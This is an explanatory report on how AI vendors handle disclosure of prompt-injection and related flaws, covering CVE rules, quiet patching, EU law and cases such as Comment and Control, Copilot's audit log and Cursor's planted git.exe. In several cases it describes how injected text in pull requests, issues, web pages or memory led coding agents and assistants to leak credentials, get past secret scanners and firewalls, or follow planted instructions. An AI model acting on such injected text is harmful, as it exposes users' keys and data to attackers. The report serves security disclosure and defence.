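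The number of attempts matters too, so the success rate for one attempt isn't enough to work out the risk from a persistent attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an older Gray Swan test in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate with 100 would have been more than 99%. It was probably lower because some attacks or situations are much easier than others, so repeating a weak attack gains little.

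Even when no test attack succeeds, the true success rate may not be zero. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers also look for whatever the tests missed rather than choosing attacks at random, as Radware did with OpenAI's rule about web addresses.

Both companies have released newer models since these tests. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of one of Anthropic's later system cards, finds that resistance to indirect injection has improved again.

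### Can vendors eliminate prompt injection?

David C thinks developers may never be able to stop models from mistaking data for instructions, because training and markers only add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. David C therefore compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using them where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

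OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5. Rehberger likewise says that it has no deterministic fix. The strongest evidence against this view is how far attackers' success rates have fallen since then. But David C's argument is about whether developers can guarantee that a model will keep instructions and data apart, and a model could become very hard to fool without that guarantee. A very low failure rate may be good enough for a shopping assistant, but a single failure could be serious for an agent that can read a company's entire mailbox, and attackers can keep trying.

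This is why the NCSC emphasizes limiting the damage. David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and logs that would reveal an attacker's failed attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the agency's later guidance, which draws on work with four allied countries, also warns against giving agents overly broad access to data and tools.

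### What "fixed" should specify

A vendor that calls a prompt injection fixed should at least tell the researcher which part of the attack it changed. For example, Radware could test the claim "ChatGPT can no longer add data to web addresses", and that wording makes clear that ChatGPT can still open an attacker's address. The vendor should also say where the fix applies. Blocking an attack in Word may not block it in Excel, because Copilot's security policies have varied between applications.

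If a vendor repairs a flaw by training or filtering, it should report the attack's success rate before and after, the number of attempts and how much the testers varied the attack. A researcher who tries the old prompt a few times cannot learn much. Suppose a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 5%. Ten new attempts would all fail about 60% of the time, so the flaw could easily seem to be fixed. The researcher would need 59 failures in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 5%, and that result would apply only to the wording tested.

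Blocking new attacks on a product's memory does not necessarily delete instructions that earlier attacks planted there. Varonis found that an instruction planted in Copilot Personal's memory stayed active until the user removed it, even if the user changed their password. A complete fix would also find and delete such instructions, or at least tell users to check for them.

"Until the flaw is fixed" is therefore a poor disclosure deadline for prompt injection. The deadline may never arrive if "fixed" means that the model no longer follows attackers' instructions, and it may arrive while the attack still works if "fixed" means that the vendor has announced a repair. A researcher and vendor could instead agree on a specific change that both can check, such as closing the font route in every version of Copilot, with a fixed date in case the vendor does not finish. When the only repair is more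 training, it may never be clear when the work is done, so a fixed date is more practical.

Tenable's handling of the ChatGPT link flaw shows the value of a fixed publication date. OpenAI announced a fix 15 days after Tenable reported the flaw. Tenable retested it, reported that the attack still worked and kept to its publication date, 90 days after the original report. If it had published when OpenAI announced the first fix, it would have released a working attack. OpenAI announced further repairs on day 87, after Tenable had twice reminded it of the date.

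## Quiet patching and whether users are told

Security researchers call it quiet patching when a vendor fixes a flaw without publicly disclosing that it existed. This is easy with hosted products because users may notice no change. Microsoft published an advisory and a CVE number for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Two months later it fixed another Copilot flaw but told the person who had reported it that it did not plan to inform customers.

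### What the CVE rules ask for

The CVE catalogue used to exclude flaws in cloud services, as *CVE and Cloud Services, Part 1* (Seifried and Chin, 2018) described for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The current edition of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, forbids numbering authorities from deciding whether to include a flaw solely by the type of technology, such as cloud services or artificial intelligence. If every affected product is fully hosted, the record must carry a tag marking this.

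The flaw still has to be a vulnerability, which the programme defines as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A prompt injection that leaks a user's mail easily fits this definition, while a court case made up by a model generally doesn't.

Under one rule, getting past a detection method that is "inherently imperfect" should not count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A researcher who only rewords an injection until the filter misses it would therefore probably not get a vulnerability number. The gap in Copilot's link filter that EchoLeak used is different because it was a specific flaw that Microsoft could correct.

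The rules recommend publishing a flaw, with a number, when it could cause significant harm or when anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess their own risk. The second condition can apply even when there is no patch to install. A hospital, for example, might still need to work out whether somebody has read its records.

The programme's rules say that a vendor "should" disclose a serious flaw, not that it "must", so a vendor can keep quiet about one without breaking a binding rule. However, an authority must not assign a number to a flaw that it does not intend to disclose, unless the flaw is already public or someone else is expected to publish it. A vendor that keeps a flaw quiet therefore has a reason not to number it, so the lack of a number is not evidence that the flaw was minor.

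If a vendor refuses to assign a number to a flaw, researchers can seek one elsewhere. Once a flaw is public, the vendor has 72 hours to respond to a request for a number. If it declines or does not answer, the organisation that supervises it, called a root, must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the root must have another authority number it within a further 72 hours. If the flaw is not yet public and the vendor admits it but won't number it, the researcher can ask an authority of last resort.

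The August edition also requires each authority to offer a way to request numbers without terms that restrict their assignment or publication. An authority that offers none loses its right to decide first. The rule could help people who find flaws in products whose only reporting channel is a bug bounty with strict confidentiality terms, but it probably does not release researchers who have already accepted those terms.

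### Microsoft's threshold

Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) introduced cloud service CVEs, which the company called a new class of vulnerabilities to document. From June 2024, Microsoft would assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers did not have to do anything about them.

These notices can be very short. TechBriefly (2025) describes a group that Microsoft published in May 2025. One was for a flaw in Power Apps, a tool for building business software, that could let an attacker obtain information over a network. For each flaw, Microsoft wrote that it had fully mitigated the problem and that "There is no action for users of this service to take". EchoLeak's advisory, a month later, followed the same pattern.

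OpenAI's practice is more restrictive because it generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to server-side flaws. This seems to conflict with the CVE rule against basing that decision on the technology alone, unless OpenAI also considers the harm each flaw could do and whether customers need to know about it.

Microsoft's policy is also narrower than the CVE recommendation. It depends on a flaw's severity, while the recommendation also covers flaws that leave customers with a risk to assess. Microsoft rates the severity itself, so customers may never hear about a cloud flaw that it rates one step below "critical".

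### Comment and Control

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where developers store and discuss code. On most public projects, anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A project can use a service called GitHub Actions to run a job on a temporary machine whenever an issue or pull request arrives.

AI companies offer agents that can check a software project's pull requests for security flaws or reply to its issues. These agents need credentials, such as a key that charges their model use to the project's account and a token that lets them write to the project. They also have to read text from strangers.

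Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found that this text could make the agents reveal the credentials. Guan first tested an Anthropic agent, then tested two others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* identifies Liu and Zhong as researchers at Johns Hopkins University. On 15 April 2026 Guan published the attacks as "Comment and Control", a pun on the "command and control" servers that attackers use to direct hacked machines. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces the post.

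Anthropic's agent, Claude Code Security Review, inserted each pull request's title directly into its prompt. Guan used a title to instruct Claude to list the programs running on the machine and their settings, which included the credentials. Claude reported the result as a "security finding", and the agent posted it as a comment on the pull request. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, which few people read.

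Google's Gemini CLI Action replied to issues. Researchers added comments to an issue, including a fake section labelled as trusted content, and Gemini published its own key in a public reply.

GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code for issues developers assign to it, was harder to attack. GitHub had added three defences outside the model. One removed credentials from the settings of any command the agent ran, another scanned each of the agent's changes for credentials before it was published, and the third was a firewall that limited which servers the agent could contact.

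Guan got past all three defences. The first cleaned only the command's own settings, so a command could still read the credentials from other programs on the machine. Rewriting the data in a standard encoding hid it from the scanner. The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub, so the agent delivered the stolen data there, as a file in a pull request. The instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so the developer who assigned the issue to Copilot would have seen only a harmless request.

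Not every project that used these agents was exposed, because GitHub by default withholds a project's credentials from jobs that run on a pull request from an outsider's copy of the code. Some projects turn this protection off, and Guan's post includes no estimate of how many.

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, slightly higher than Microsoft's score for EchoLeak, and paid $100. It stopped the agent from using the command in Guan's demonstration and added security advice to its documentation, but said the agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google accepted the report and paid $1,337.

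GitHub first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then sent GitHub parts of Copilot's code, which showed that the company had built a filter to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but described the flaw as a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was still exploring ways to restrict access.

The exact dates below come from Black & White Path, which summarizes Guan's post in *Prompt Injection Threat*, and the amounts are those Guan gives.

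| Company | Reported | Fixed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 | $100, 25 November 2025 |
| Google | 29 October 2025 | No exact date | $1,337, 20 January 2026 |
| GitHub | 8 February 2026 | Disputed | $500, 4 March 2026 |

VibecodedThis's *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* gives only October to November 2025 as the date of Google's fix. Black & White Path says GitHub deployed a fix on 4 March, but GitHub's reply to Guan suggests the work was unfinished. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but Guan's post includes the amount.

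The Next Web also reports that none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Users who had not updated Anthropic's agent therefore had no public warning for 141 days, from the fix in November until Guan's post.

The CVE rules already applied to AI products when the companies kept quiet about these flaws. The Next Web suggests they did so partly because no established framework exists for disclosing flaws in AI agents, but that is a weak excuse given these rules. A flaw that its own vendor scores at 9.4 clearly has the potential for significant harm. The three agents did not share code, so each flaw should have had its own CVE number under the rules.

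Anthropic could argue that the agent was never meant to read text from strangers. The current CVE rules let an authority exclude default settings whose risks are well documented and widely known, but they recommend treating surprising or poorly documented defaults as vulnerabilities. Anthropic added its security advice after Guan's report, so the advice did not help anyone who had set up the agent earlier.

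Anthropic's repair was also narrow. Guan pointed out that blocking one command left other ways to read the same data, including system files that hold each program's settings. Microsoft (2026) later found that a related product, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose credentials through a file of this kind. Anthropic had restricted the commands Claude could run in the Action, but not the tool it used to read files. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in Claude Code version 2.1.128, and Microsoft published the finding in June.

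Anthropic has since assigned a CVE number to at least one similar flaw. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) covers research presented that August showing that a single malicious GitHub issue could compromise coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316. That CVE does not cover the earlier Comment and Control research, so the gap in that record remains. But the assignment shows that Anthropic sees no general obstacle to assigning CVEs to flaws that begin with a prompt injection.

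### The missing audit-log entries

Companies keep audit logs to record who opened which files. If an employee copies confidential plans before joining a competitor, the log may be the only evidence. When someone asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file, the log should show that Copilot opened it on that person's behalf.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio was testing a product that relied on Microsoft Copilot's audit log when he noticed that the log sometimes omitted files Copilot had used. He found that asking Copilot to leave out the link to a file also left the file out of the log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* says that this could also happen by accident. A dishonest employee could have done it deliberately, with no technical skill.

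Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the problem slightly more narrowly, as missing details in the records of Copilot's use of SharePoint files. If the log still recorded the conversations themselves, administrators could search for those with no file listed. But an entry with no file would be only weak evidence of the flaw, because people also ask Copilot many questions that involve no file.

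Korman reported the problem the same day. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft still said on its tracking page that it was trying to reproduce the flaw. On 2 August, Microsoft told Korman it would release the full fix on 17 August and that Korman could publish on 18 August. Korman then asked about a CVE number.

Microsoft replied that it issues CVE numbers "when customers need to take action to stay protected". Korman pointed out that this contradicted its own 2024 policy. Microsoft then gave a different reason for not issuing one, saying it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman accepts that the second reason fit Microsoft's policy but objects to the policy itself, because the CVE rules recommend a number whenever someone other than the vendor has a risk to assess.

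On 14 August, Microsoft said on a call that it had no plans to tell customers. Customers learned of the problem from Korman's article, published on 19 August. Korman later discovered that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the AI security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Customers may therefore have had unreliable logs for at least a year.

Microsoft's fix made later log entries reliable but did not restore the ones already missing. A hospital that uses its log to show who has looked at patient records would need to know that some entries from before 18 August might be missing, and so would a company that had used its log to investigate an employee and found nothing. Neither could have learned this from the log, which looks the same whether an entry is missing or nobody opened the file.

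### When silence is defensible

Vendors have reasonable arguments for quiet patching. If users don't need to do anything, a notice wastes their time. It might also point attackers to a weakness that the vendor has only partly fixed. Security teams already receive more warnings than they can read, so each unnecessary one makes an urgent one easier to miss.

The arguments against telling users are strongest when the flaw is in a hosted service and the vendor has fully fixed it, has good logs and has found no sign that anyone exploited it. An administrator who reads about such a flaw has nothing to do in response. Even so, a short notice takes little effort to publish. Security teams can use the CVE tag for hosted services to filter these records out of their urgent work, which largely addresses the concern about too many alarms.

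A notice can also leave out the attack method. No one could have rebuilt the EchoLeak attack from its advisory, for example. The risk to a hosted product is greatest when the fix is partial, as with ShadowLeak, whose fix Radware bypassed within weeks. The vendor then has a good reason to delay the details, but customers also have more reason to want a warning, because they are still exposed.

Notices about flaws in hosted products also let customers compare what has gone wrong with different assistants, and let competitors check their own products for the same weakness. But vendors that publish more may look less secure than vendors that publish nothing, which gives companies a commercial reason to stay silent that has little to do with protecting users. Outsiders cannot tell how common quiet patches are because they see only the ones that someone reveals.

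The case for silence is much weaker for software that customers install or pin to one version. Developers often pin the tools they run in GitHub Actions so that a hijacked update cannot run automatically. Pinning also keeps out security fixes until the developer chooses a newer version, so without a notice, developers who take this precaution could be the last to get the fix. Security scanners mostly look for known CVE numbers, so they would not have flagged the old version of Anthropic's agent, as The Next Web points out.

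Silence also hid little from attackers in this case, because Anthropic made the change in a public code repository, where anyone could see that it had blocked a particular command. An attacker who was watching could have guessed why, and AI models have made such guesses much easier. A developer with a dozen tools to maintain was less likely than an attacker to be reading the changes to each one.

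A fix cannot undo earlier exposure. If someone stole a project's credentials through Comment and Control, they could keep using them after the agent was updated. The project would have to cancel the old credentials and issue new ones, and its developers could also search old comments and logs for signs of theft. Even users who received the fix automatically therefore needed to know about the flaw so they could take these steps.

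A vendor that fears a public notice could write privately to affected customers. Microsoft knows which organisations had Copilot licences before August 2025 and could have told them that their logs might be incomplete, causing little alarm among anyone else. A private notice would still have been a poor substitute for a public one in some cases, such as a lawsuit in which the other side wants to know whether a company's log is reliable.

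### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, governs some of these decisions. It sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which means most hardware and software sold in the EU. The requirements come into force in stages.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. These reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and are not public.

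The manufacturer also has to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and tell them about anything they can do to protect themselves. If it doesn't do this in good time, the authorities can inform users instead. These duties also cover products that were already on the market.

Under the Act, a flaw is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration does not count. If Microsoft was right that nobody had attacked customers through EchoLeak, the reporting duty would not have covered that flaw even if the Act had been in force.

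From 11 December 2027, the Act will apply a broader requirement to ordinary flaws. Once a security update is available, manufacturers will have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and effects, the products affected and how users can deal with it. In justified cases, they may delay this until users have had a chance to install the update. Manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, which many of the AI vendors in the Edinburgh study lacked.

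Products already on the market by that date are exempt from the publication requirement unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The exemption may cover few AI products because they change often, though an ordinary security update would not normally count as a substantial modification.

The Act's reach over hosted AI is less clear. It covers a remote service if the product's manufacturer designed the service, or had it designed under the manufacturer's responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. A coding agent that runs on a laptop and depends on its maker's own hosted model seems to meet this test. Copilot might too when it works inside an installed copy of Word. An assistant available only through a website, with no app or other product behind it, would generally fall outside the Act. The NIS2 Directive, the EU cybersecurity law that covers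 cloud providers, may still require the assistant's operator to report significant incidents, but it has no equivalent duty to publish every fixed flaw.

Many AI products combine parts from different companies. If a small firm sells a coding agent that relies on another company's hosted model, that model is not part of the firm's product under the test, because the firm did not design it. The firm would still have to publish flaws in its own program, but a flaw that the model's supplier fixed on its own servers might not have to be published at all.

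Comment and Control is closer to the kind of case the Act was written for, because developers choose which version of an agent to run. The Act exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but that exemption may not cover an agent that brings its maker paying customers for a model. If it doesn't, then after December 2027 the maker would have to publish a notice with any repair like Anthropic's in November 2025.

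The audit-log flaw is a harder case. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, and it is unclear whether such a change counts as a "security update" that triggers publication. The duty to inform users of active exploitation would probably not have helped, because it requires reliable evidence of misuse, and the flaw's main effect was to keep that evidence out of the log.

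## What happens when researchers publish before a fix

When a report leads to neither a fix nor a reply, the researcher has to decide whether users are safer if the flaw stays secret or becomes public. Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, faced this choice with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Mindgard had found an ordinary software flaw, not a prompt injection. The attack didn't involve an AI model, so Cursor could remove the flaw completely by changing its code.

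### Cursor and the planted program

Programmers keep a project's code in a folder called a repository and track changes to it with a program called Git. They often download repositories from strangers. When a user opened one in the code editor Cursor, the editor ran Git to get information about the project. On Windows, Cursor looked for Git in several places, including the folder the user had opened. If that folder contained a file named git.exe, Cursor ran it without asking, and the program could then read the user's code, keys and cloud credentials.

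Mindgard demonstrated the flaw by renaming the Windows Calculator git.exe and putting it in a repository. Cursor ran the file repeatedly while the project was open, and Calculator windows piled up on the screen. Cursor is based on Microsoft's editor VS Code, but Mindgard's founder told The Hacker News (2026) that VS Code does not have this problem and that Cursor introduced it.

In *Cursor 0day* (2026), Mindgard reports that it found the flaw on 15 December 2025 and emailed Cursor's security address the same day. After a month without a reply, it asked on LinkedIn for a contact at the company. Cursor's head of security then explained that an automated invitation to the company's private bug bounty had failed. Mindgard resubmitted the report on 15 January through HackerOne, which hosts the bounty.

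The programme closed the report the next day as "informative" and out of scope. When Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the flaw, reopened the report and confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April but learned nothing. On 1 June it told HackerOne it intended to publish, though its timeline lists no direct warning to Cursor. It published full details on 14 July, 211 days after its first report.

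Cursor was dealing with other researchers during this time. The Hacker News found 33 advisories on Cursor's site, including one about another Git-related flaw dated 13 February, three days before Mindgard asked for an update and got no reply. Cursor therefore had a working process for reports it accepted. Its initial decision that Mindgard's report was out of scope may have mattered more than any general lack of capacity.

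Mindgard could hardly have warned users without revealing the attack, because it is obvious to anyone who knows that Cursor runs a git.exe from the folder it opens. EchoLeak, by contrast, took months to develop. But the warning also let users protect themselves. Mindgard advised administrators to stop Windows from running programs in the folders where developers keep repositories, and everyone else to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable virtual machine.

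### Cursor's response

Cursor answered on its forum the next day. In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), it called the report out of scope because customers choose which repositories to open and share responsibility for what is in them. It also admitted it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner". It recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode.

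Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) points out that Workspace Trust is off by default and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. Workspace Trust would have helped only if Cursor looked for Git after checking whether the user trusted the folder, and neither company had publicly tested that.

A company can reasonably exclude a type of flaw from its bounty and still be responsible for fixing it. Developers often open a stranger's code to find out whether it is safe, so they need to be able to look at it without running it. Other makers of developer tools have treated the same mistake as theirs to fix. In 2020, Git Credential Manager Core, a program that stores passwords for Git, had a nearly identical flaw, which received a CVE number and a patch.

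Cursor did not assign a CVE number. VulnCheck, which is also a numbering authority, issued CVE-2026-63093 on 17 July. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10 on the current version of the CVSS scale.

### When Cursor fixed the flaw

In August, Cursor updated its forum post to say that the editor now finds Git by its full path and refuses any copy in the folder the user has opened. Cursor told users to install version 3.13.25 or later but did not say when the fix first reached them.

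Press reports give an earlier date. Ofonagoro (2026) wrote on 28 July, in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, that Cursor had patched the flaw shortly before Mindgard published. In the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026), a customer cites press reports that quote a spokesperson as saying Cursor "addressed" it on 13 July. But in *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*, Rudra (2026) quotes a spokesperson telling the news site Dark Reading that "we are addressing this", which suggests the work was unfinished. Cursor's post of 15 July does not mention a fix, which would be strange if the company had released one two days earlier.

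The tests also leave the date uncertain. Mindgard last confirmed the flaw on 30 April, in version 3.2.16, and had not tested the version current when it published. The customer on the forum tried a planted git.exe in "a recent build" and found that it no longer ran, even with Workspace Trust off. Cursor therefore fixed the flaw between 30 April and the August update. The 13 July date might refer to a change that Cursor's developers made that day and users received later.

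The customer's security team had paused the company's use of Cursor after Mindgard's post and would not accept press articles as proof of a fix. Cursor eventually confirmed in the thread that it had changed how the editor finds Git, and promised to improve how it communicates such issues.

### The same mistake in other coding tools

Cymulate, which sells software that simulates attacks, reported flaws similar to the one Mindgard found to several vendors in early 2026. Four of the five affected products would run a planted program from the project folder. The fifth, Amazon's Kiro, had a different flaw. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) describes how the vendors responded.

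| Product | Reported in 2026 | Vendor's response by early June |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini CLI | 4 January | Accepted the report, no patch |
| Amazon's Kiro | 2 February | Fixed the flaw and assigned a CVE number |
| Cursor CLI | 10 February | Closed the report after eight days |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 11 February | Paid a bounty, rated the flaw low, set no date for a fix |
| OpenAI's Codex desktop app | 2 March | Closed the report after eight days |

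OpenAI reasoned that an attacker who could replace git.exe must already have access to the computer. But the attacker does not need to replace anything, because the extra git.exe arrives with the repository. Cursor said that findings of this kind "lack an attack vector", meaning a way for the malicious program to reach the victim. Yet Cymulate had shown that Cursor's own agent could provide one. An instruction hidden in a project's documentation (a prompt injection) could make the agent write a program to the folder. Because of an ordinary software flaw, Cursor CLI, the command-line version of the agent, would then run that program after the next restart.

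Kiro's flaw also began with a prompt injection, which could make the agent write a settings file containing a command. Kiro would run that command the next time the user opened the project. Amazon now requires the user's approval before the agent changes such files.

### Rehberger's month of AI bugs

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, who also found the Copilot font attack, published 29 posts about AI products, mostly coding agents. He aimed to raise awareness of flaws in AI agents, according to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025). He had first reported the flaws privately. Some vendors fixed them within days, while others ignored the reports for months or stopped replying.

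At least five of the 29 posts describe flaws that had gone more than 120 days without a known fix. Three are about Devin, a coding agent from Cognition. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* shows that text on a website could make Devin download and run malware. Rehberger reported the Devin flaws on 6 April, and Cognition acknowledged them a few days later but did not answer questions about a fix. The other two are about OpenHands, an open-source agent. Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* describes a prompt injection that stole a user's GitHub access token through an image address. Rehberger reported it on 13 March and published on 9 August.

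The count of five posts is a minimum. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed the first 15 posts and found "an alarming number of cases" in which the vendor had not fixed the problem within 90 or 120 days. The five posts come from reports to only two vendors.

Windsurf, another coding agent, does not quite belong in the count. Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* (2025) describes an injection in a source file that made the agent read a developer's secrets and send them out through a tool for opening web pages. Rehberger wrote that three months had passed since the report of 30 May, but the wait was probably about 83 days, since the post was the 21st in a daily August series. He left out the text of the injection because Windsurf had not fixed the flaw.

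Two of the three vendors responded when Rehberger published. OpenHands replied on the day of his first post about it, although he had also emailed the company the day before. Five days later, the company published Brennan (2025), *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents*, which gives general advice on reducing the risk. Windsurf contacted him around the time of his first post on its product and promised fixes, but gave no date.

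Windsurf's promise did not lead to a quick fix. On 5 September, Tenable (2025) was still suggesting that Windsurf require approval for the same web page tool, and on 9 October it was still asking for an update. HiddenLayer (2025), another security company, had reported a similar leak on 1 August. It published its findings on 17 October, after 77 days without a reply.

### Slack AI and ChatGPT

In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor waited only six days after reporting a flaw in Slack's AI assistant before publishing it. PromptArmor had told Slack that the assistant would follow instructions that an attacker had posted in a public channel. If a colleague later asked the assistant for a key stored in a private channel, it could answer with a link that sent the key to the attacker when clicked. Slack decided that the evidence was insufficient, and released a patch only after PromptArmor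 published. PromptArmor had less reason to wait than Mindgard did in January, because Slack had already rejected its report and was not known to be working on a fix.

The process was slower when Tenable reported a flaw to OpenAI. ChatGPT uses a second model to read web pages, which should keep text on those pages away from the user's stored memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (2025) describes how a comment on a website could make the second model print instructions that ChatGPT then followed. An attacker could use this to add false memories or steal the user's existing ones.

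OpenAI first told Tenable to report the flaw through Bugcrowd, which Tenable said it could not use. Tenable sent the full report by other means on 30 December 2024 and had asked for an update six times by 16 March 2025. Its timeline shows no reply, and it published the flaw as unpatched.

| Case | Days from report to publication | Status at publication | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | 6 | Report rejected | Patch soon afterwards |
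| ChatGPT memories, 2025 | At least 76 | Unpatched | No later fix listed in Tenable's advisory |
| Devin, 2025 | 122 to 124 | No known fix | No reply mentioned in Rehberger's posts |
| OpenHands, 2025 | 149 and 150 | No known fix | A reply, then general advice |
| Windsurf, 2025 | About 83 | Unfixed | A promise of fixes, without a date |
| Cursor, 2026 | 211 | Disputed | Fix confirmed in August |

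### Does publication cause fixes?

Slack and Cursor are the best evidence that publishing a flaw leads companies to fix it. Both companies had dismissed a report, and both confirmed a fix after the report became public. Cursor had said that customers were responsible for the risk, but it later changed its code. Press coverage and worried customers are the most obvious explanation for this reversal.

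The date of the fix is disputed. If Cursor fixed the flaw on 13 July, publication on 14 July cannot have prompted the fix. But Mindgard had told HackerOne six weeks earlier that it would publish, and Cursor may have acted because it knew this. Someone at Cursor may also have fixed the flaw for an unrelated reason. Cursor has not explained the decision, and the timing alone cannot show why it fixed the flaw.

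A threat to publish may be enough to prompt a fix. OpenAI announced further repairs to the ChatGPT link flaw just before Tenable's deadline. For the memory flaw, Tenable's timeline shows only requests for updates, without a deadline, and OpenAI did not fix the flaw before publication. The memory flaw may have been harder to fix, so the comparison only suggests that the deadline mattered, but it is consistent with Project Zero's experience with deadlines.

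Cursor has also fixed a flaw quickly without prior publication. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security, another security company, reported on 20 July 2026. Cursor CLI could run a command from a downloaded repository before asking whether the user trusted the repository. Cursor released a fix three days later, then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory. Manifold said the command could still run outside the agent's sandbox.

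This could mean that private reports work well when a flaw is easy to fix. But Manifold's report arrived six days after Mindgard's post, when Cursor was under unusual scrutiny, so the earlier publicity may have sped up this fix too. If so, publishing one flaw can speed up fixes for others, and comparing each flaw before and after its own publication would not show this effect.

Publication seems less likely to lead to a fix when the fix would make the product less useful. Willison thought fixes would have this effect for most of the unfixed flaws in Rehberger's series. Rehberger advised Cognition to block Devin's outgoing connections by default, but an agent that cannot reach the internet is worse at looking up documentation or installing software. By contrast, Cursor lost almost no functionality by ignoring a git.exe in the project folder. Easy repairs are also the ones a vendor is most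 likely to make without publicity, so it is harder to tell how much publication contributed.

A flaw can return even after it has been fixed and made public. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) covers eight more flaws that Manifold found in coding agents. The agents ran Git in the background, and Git ran commands named in a repository's settings. In November 2025, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running Git before the user approved a folder. The security company Sonar wrote publicly about the problem in April 2026, but Manifold found the same behaviour in a version released in June. Anthropic soon fixed it again. Four of the eight flaws, including a different one in Claude Code, were still unpatched when Manifold published in September.

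These cases are also a poor sample of unfixed flaws, because researchers chose to make them public and frustrating experiences make better stories than uneventful ones. Mindgard, Cymulate, Manifold, Tenable, HiddenLayer and PromptArmor all sell security products or services, so they benefit from publicity. Cymulate's post advertises simulations of the attacks it describes. These commercial interests don't make the findings false, and HackerOne reproduced Mindgard's. But the accounts come mostly from the researchers, and Mindgard carelessly gives the number of Cursor versions released while it waited as both "more than 70" and "197+".

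The sample also leaves out researchers who gave up and published nothing. Their reports are needed to measure the effect of publication, because they would show how often vendors eventually fix flaws without public pressure. A bounty platform such as HackerOne could compare published and unpublished reports, because it has records of both. It would have to allow for other differences between them, since researchers may be more likely to publish serious flaws or ones that vendors have refused to fix.

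### Did attackers use the published details?

None of these cases includes a confirmed attack that used the published details. Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. CISA's entry in the CVE record for Cursor lists exploitation as "poc", meaning that a proof of concept existed but CISA knew of no attacks. But the entry dates from 17 July, only three days after Mindgard published.

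Attackers try prompt injection against real projects. Microsoft began its research on the Claude Code GitHub Action after seeing attempted injections in public repositories. But it is unclear whether the attackers had learned the technique from published research or worked it out themselves.

The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that publication was harmless. Cursor runs on its users' computers, so the company might not detect a planted program. A developer whose cloud credentials were stolen might notice the misuse weeks later and never connect it to a repository they had opened. For the same reasons, nobody can rule out that attackers used the flaw during the seven months Mindgard kept it private.

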